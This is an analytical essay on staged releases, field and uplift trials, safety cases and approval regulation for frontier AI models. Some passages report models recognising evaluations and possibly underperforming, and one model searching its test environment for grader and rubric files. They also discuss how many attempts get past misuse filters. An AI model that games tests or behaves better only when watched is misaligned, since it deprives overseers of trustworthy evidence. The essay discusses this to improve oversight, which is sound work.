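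Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. These changes address the main failure, but they don't include a slower rollout. Volunteers may be unusually keen on new models, so their complaints will be more informative than their praise.

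The new policy also does not specify how much expert unease should stop a launch. If a single objection is enough, OpenAI may block many good updates. It could learn how much weight to give objections by recording each one before launch and checking later whether it pointed to a real problem.

### What a 1 per cent stage can reveal

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so a release to 1 per cent of them would reach 12 million people. A release of that size would include far more people than any trial in medicine or policing, but it can still miss a harm that would affect many people after full release.

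| Users harmed each week | Expected cases at 1% | Chance of no cases at 1% | Expected cases at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 12 | Almost none | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.2 | 30% | 120 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.12 | 89% | 12 |

In the middle row, a company that waited one week would have a 30 per cent chance of missing a harm that was about to affect 120 people a week. Waiting three weeks would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. The company could instead raise the share to 5 per cent in the second week. The two weeks together would then produce 7.2 expected cases, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 1,000. The second plan is faster, but it exposes more people to the harm before anyone knows about it.

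These figures assume that the company recognises every case. That might be realistic if the model does something obvious, such as deleting a user's files, but it is much less realistic if a user follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later, because the company sees only the conversation.

Many harms also happen without the new model. Suppose 1 in 100,000 users has a mental health crisis in a given week after a worrying conversation with the old version. The 1 per cent group would then have about 120 such crises a week even if the update changed nothing. One or two extra cases would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Even if the company used the other 99 per cent of its users as the comparison group, the number of crises would have to rise by nearly 30 per cent before the company could reliably detect the increase in one week's data. At full release, an increase of that size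 would mean more than 3,000 extra crises a week.

A small first stage works well for catching common faults, like the flattery in GPT-4o, and rare faults that are unmistakable when they occur. To detect a small increase in a familiar problem, a company has to keep the release partial for longer, with a larger group of users, and use a sequential test if it wants to check the results every day.

### Claude Mythos Preview

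Anthropic restricted access much more tightly for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests. In April, Anthropic published the 244-page card but gave the model only to selected partners. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a system card for a model it was not offering commercially.

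Anthropic restricted the model on the evidence of tests of its abilities. The model had done so well in standard hacking exercises that they could no longer measure its progress, and it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. That ability could help criminals attack software or help its owners repair it. Anthropic therefore gave vetted organisations access for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before such models became widely available.

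This was a sensible reason for a restricted release, but it did not make the release a trial. If the purpose was to give defenders a head start, the natural outcome measure was the share of serious flaws fixed. Anthropic could have made wider access depend on that share. It announced no plans for a commercial release at the time.

Wider access came later in 2026 with two newer models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, as it had done with the preview, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Because the safeguards were the main difference between the two models, the decision to release Fable 5 publicly seems to have depended on whether they were good enough to prevent misuse rather than on what the partners had achieved.

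The partner stage could have provided some of the evidence for that decision. According to *Project Glasswing*, another summary of the system card, automated classifiers monitored the partners' conversations for misuse but did not block them, which was a form of silent running. If these trusted defenders were doing legitimate work, every flagged conversation was probably a false alarm, so Anthropic could estimate how often a blocking filter would obstruct honest security researchers.

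The partners' conversations could not show how many real attacks the filter would miss, because the partners were not attacking anyone. Red teams have to measure that. If they make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the filter could still let through 1 attempt in 100, by the rule of three. An attacker who made 300 attempts against a filter with that miss rate would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A filter that looks excellent in testing may therefore only slow down a persistent attacker, unless the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

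### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced or described several measures to slow Anthropic down. One delays a release, another delays a research use, and a third delays a training run. Unlike a stopping rule, a simple delay ends after a set time, regardless of what anyone has found.

Anthropic's pause in releases comes closest to a stopping rule. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no fixed end date and has already delayed some launches. But Amodei's description of it gives no figure for how many attacks a classifier may miss, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the classifiers had reached the standard or the company had lowered it.

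Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This delay could become a stopping rule if the company said which findings during those two weeks would extend it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a longer wait in legislation, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

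A longer wait can provide much more evidence if staff use the model for other work in the meantime. Suppose they give it 10,000 tasks a day and monitor all of them. Fourteen days without a serious incident would put the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 47,000 tasks, while 90 days would lower it to 1 in 300,000. Neither figure would mean much if the model behaved well only because it detected the monitoring.

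The third measure postpones the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the first and longest phase of its training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He added that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which means the company will review its own progress.

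Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks while its research on better methods continues and makes the later training run more productive. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

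Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later phases of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a trick. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, which would be a lot to give up just to disguise a normal schedule. The evaluators inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its earlier training plans and publish what they found.

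### Outside auditors and the power to block a release

Other companies have made promises about oversight, but few about when they would hold a model back. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each has since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027.

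None of these deadlines makes a release wait for an audit, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that company boards would review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A board could refuse to release a model after a bad report, but it might not receive the report until millions of people were already using the model. The companies could fix this by promising not to put any frontier model on general release until the board has read an audit of it.

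Congress is considering stronger conditions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. When the evidence is unclear, an approval requirement keeps the model unreleased until the company justifies releasing it, whereas a power to block lets the release go ahead unless officials can justify stopping it.

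Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public" before commercial release and before internal use at the company. He wants a defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is still so weak.

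## How far field-trial standards carry over to frontier models

An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act would treat a frontier model much as governments treat a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs this way. Companies test thoroughly because the FDA can refuse approval, and the test results give the FDA a basis for refusing.

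### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval workable for drugs. Frontier AI meets some of them.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define what it is approving | A molecule | Partly, since further training or new tools can change a model's risks |
| The regulator knows who the developers are | Few companies work on any one disease | Largely, as long as training stays so expensive |
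| Tests can measure the main risks | Doctors know where to look, such as the liver | Poorly, for catastrophic risks |
| The regulator can see the tests | Companies register a drug before they try it on people | Only if the law gives it access |
| Unapproved products are hard to sell | Insurers rarely pay for them | Partly, since large training runs are easy to detect but foreign developers may be out of reach |

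Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and risk measurement the greatest obstacles. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Drug regulators can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Red teaming can miss unforeseen dangers, just as banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

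Approval just before sale would also come too late to prevent harm from a frontier model's theft or internal use. A drug that fails its trials is harmless if it stays on the shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it.

These obstacles may shrink. A 1906 law let the American government remove bad drugs from sale but not approve them first. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. Trial methods developed alongside the law, and tests of AI could too. But drug regulation often improved after a disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan for harms a society might not recover from. The history of drug approval is a good reason to start building tests and inspection powers, but it gives less reason to think a regulator could use them well today.

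### Many uses and frequent updates

A drug trial tests a treatment for a particular condition. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management standards likewise start with a product's intended use, which is hard to specify for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts. A field trial could not cover everything people do with such a model.

The best approach is to test a frontier model's most important uses separately. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested GPT-4o in primary care, and a clinic can learn from the results without knowing how well the model drafts contracts. Drug regulation also leaves some uses untested, since doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions other than those it was approved for. But a company that releases a model to the public makes every use available at once, so separate trials are more useful to a clinic deciding whether to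 adopt the model than to the company deciding whether to release it.

Frequent updates cause a different difficulty, because a model, unlike a drug, may change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gained access to GPT-5 partway through, after OpenAI released it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial and treating the result as evidence about that version, task and group of users.

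Keeping the same model version throughout a trial makes the results easier to interpret, but they can still go out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, by which time newer models were available. A developer could repeat the most informative part of a trial for each major new model, using the original results as a baseline.

### Deliberate misuse and harm to outsiders

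Field trials usually study ordinary users, who rarely want to attack anyone. The first 1 per cent of a model's users may include no one planning a serious attack, and any attacker among them can behave normally until general release.

Researchers can study how a model affects a dangerous task by recruiting volunteers to attempt a safe version of it. In an uplift trial, they randomly choose which volunteers can use the model, then compare how well the two groups do. The volunteers may have less time, money or determination than a real attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user, because an organised group can combine a model's advice with skills and equipment that a lone novice lacks. A reassuring result for novices therefore does not show that the risk from a trained team is low.

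Harm to people who never used the model is harder to measure. A drug's harms fall mostly on the patient who agreed to take it, but a model can help its users defraud or hack other people. Comparing users with non-users could then make the model look better than it is. If it helps each user cheat a different non-user out of £10, users end up £10 richer and non-users £10 poorer, so the model appears to be worth £20 per user even though there was no net gain.

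A company could instead release the model in some places before others and compare the harm to everyone in each place. Researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggested using phased releases this way. This would work for local harms, such as false claims against a city's welfare office, but it would not work well for online fraud, because a criminal in a city that has the model can target people in a city that does not.

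### Weights that nobody can recall

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that clear reports of safety tests are especially important when a developer releases a model's weights, because the release is irreversible. The developer can still gather evidence by first offering the model through its own service, where it can withdraw the model if necessary. But people who download the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the developer should also test a version without those refusals.

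Some developers argue that they only need to show that a release adds little to existing risks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this "marginal risk" standard to Beam, a model whose weights the company published in November 2026. The company aims to ensure that the release does not "introduce risk beyond what is already in the ecosystem". Withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

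That argument is good for a single release but weakens as releases accumulate, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add 5 per cent to the risk, every developer could call its own contribution immaterial, yet the total would rise by 63 per cent. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as people who have only the internet, would reveal the increase.

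### Models that recognise tests

A pill works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a frontier model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that, according to recent system cards, frontier models are getting better at recognising evaluations. A model that recognises an uplift trial may perform below its ability, so a low score might not mean that the model is safe.

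Reflection AI found a related behaviour when it tested models on designing DNA sequences. Of the models tested, Beam and Inkling 1T searched their working environment most actively for information about how the test would be graded. Beam looked for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, and the searches do not show that it changed its behaviour to influence the result. But they give reason to doubt that models always approach a test as they would ordinary work.

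Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. A frontier model may also recognise tests and behave better during them, so a developer can compare how often it misbehaves in tests and in monitored everyday work. A large gap would be a warning. This comparison works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while counting it, so it can't be used for the most dangerous kinds.

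### Uplift trials in biology

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half had only the internet, while the others also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the automated safety filters turned off.

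Four of the 77 people with the models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have them. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and 19 per cent without, so the trial had far less statistical power than planned. Its confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could not rule out that the models doubled it.

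People with the models did better on other measures. They succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55, *p* = 0.059), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people without the models grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it helped less.

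Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that allowed the comparison. The design was weaker than Hong and colleagues' because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in an order that was fixed rather than random.

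*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing results from written tests with results from laboratory trials. Written answers are only a proxy for laboratory work, since a novice can get the right instructions from a model and still contaminate the cells. But the laboratory trial was too small to show that better answers make no practical difference, so both results may be right.

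Companies have already used uplift trials in release decisions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's 2025 results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. McCaslin and colleagues think such trials can be valuable, but less so when outsiders cannot examine the methods.

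Reflection AI's trial before the release of Beam was much less informative. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans, and the average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of that group's total.

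Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial could not show this, because nobody in it worked without a model. It was also so small that, if nobody had succeeded with one model, five of the ten people using the other would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

To show that a model is acceptably safe, a developer should set a margin, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, and then rule out any larger uplift. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed at a task without the model, and the developer wants to rule out a rise to 10 per cent. Even if the model gives no help, the trial needs about 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that rise.

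*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, and should not aim for statistical power, because regulators and designers are not using the studies for yes-or-no decisions. Detailed descriptions are useful because they show where novices get stuck, but a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a yes-or-no decision.

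### Uplift trials in software development

Trials of useful work are easier to run because nobody has to disguise a dangerous task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

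The same research organisation, METR, began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that programmers who returned from the first trial saved 18 per cent of their time by using AI, with a confidence interval from a saving of 38 per cent to a loss of 9 per cent. For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, and the interval again included zero.

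METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

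The tasks missing from the trial were probably the ones on which AI helped most. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60 per cent on the rest, and every task would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 35 per cent. If the programmer withholds the second kind of task, the measured saving will be only 10 per cent. Random assignment cannot correct this because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

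Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies and heard about similar problems. People in control groups may use AI without permission, and both the models and people's skill with them keep changing. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. One solution for a company updating a model is to compare the new version with the old one, since the company is choosing between those two and few programmers would refuse to work with the old version.

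It also helps to test the model without a person, because neither this test nor a trial with people can substitute for the other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a trial of novices could underestimate what the models can do. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial with 40 security testers in which the researchers also let the same AI system attack the test network by itself. Working alone, the system failed to gain a foothold on any internal computer.

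### Safety cases

A trial result needs an argument to connect it to a release decision. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators have to produce safety cases, and Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI developers could do the same before large training runs. Independent assessors could then review the argument.

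A safety case for release might divide the overall claim into smaller ones that an assessor can check. This invented example concerns biological weapons.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices little help | Uplift trial | Too few participants, or a model that held back |
| The safeguards block most dangerous requests | Red teaming | A method of attack nobody tried |
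| The company would notice a persistent attacker | Monitoring during earlier stages of release | An attacker who uses many accounts |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Security tests | A hostile state with more resources than the testers |

Field-trial results usually support one of these claims and cannot establish the whole case. They matter more for some types of release than for others. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would be seriously useful to an attacker and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that its safeguards would fail. The chance of both is 2 per cent. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the safeguards, and the chance of serious help rises to 20 per cent. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs a larger and better uplift trial than a company that keeps control of its model.

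A safety case can also become a persuasive document that lists every result in the company's favour. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether they registered those criteria in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. An assessor could then see whether the evidence might have led to a different conclusion.

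### Who has to prove what

When a trial gives an unclear answer, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Given that result, someone who requires evidence of harm before restricting a model would release it, while someone who requires evidence of safety might hold it back.

Belfield favours evidence before release. He compares frontier AI with rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, which need approval in advance, and argues that people often discover what a model can do only after training or release. Regulators could require more tests or stronger safeguards before authorising a model. To avoid burdening smaller developers, he would apply the rules only above a threshold of computing power, though the threshold would miss dangerous models if better methods let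 developers train them with much less.

Opponents of licensing, including the libertarian writers Carpenter and Ezell cite, would rely more on self-regulation and on lawsuits after harm occurs. Their strongest argument is that nobody can prove a general-purpose technology safe, so a regulator who can imagine a disaster could block almost anything. Carpenter and Ezell agree that an imagined catastrophe should not automatically lead to the strictest response. But the threat of lawsuits does little to deter a company from risking harms that would cost far more than it could pay.

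The burden of proof also affects how much evidence companies collect. If the government has to prove harm, a company benefits from running a small trial, which will probably find nothing significant. If the company has to show that harm is below a set limit, a small trial leaves too much uncertainty, so the company has a reason to pay for a larger one. Research on approval regulation supports this, finding that companies test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own.

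A strict significance threshold can make a trial more likely to miss a real danger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. That is sensible for a company's claim that its product helps people. But a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous uplift at the usual threshold would have only a 50 per cent chance at the stricter one. If regulators acted only on significant results, they would let through more models that are dangerous.

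Requiring proof of safety can also lead to deaths, because people go without a useful system while they wait. Waymo's estimates imply that by June 2026 its driverless cars had been in about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. A regulator that had kept those cars off the road until the evidence was conclusive would have allowed many more injuries than it prevented. The benefits of a frontier model are more varied and harder to measure, but they also count when deciding whether to delay its release. Delay in one country may also achieve little if a developer elsewhere releases a similar model, although strict rules can spread, as when Europe moved towards America's drug rules.

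Drug regulators reduce the delay by approving some medicines on surrogate outcomes, such as tumour size, and requiring further studies after they go on sale. Companies do not always finish these studies: for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. A regulator could allow the early release of a frontier model on similar terms and make the permission expire unless the company delivered the promised evidence, but this would work only while the company still controlled the weights.
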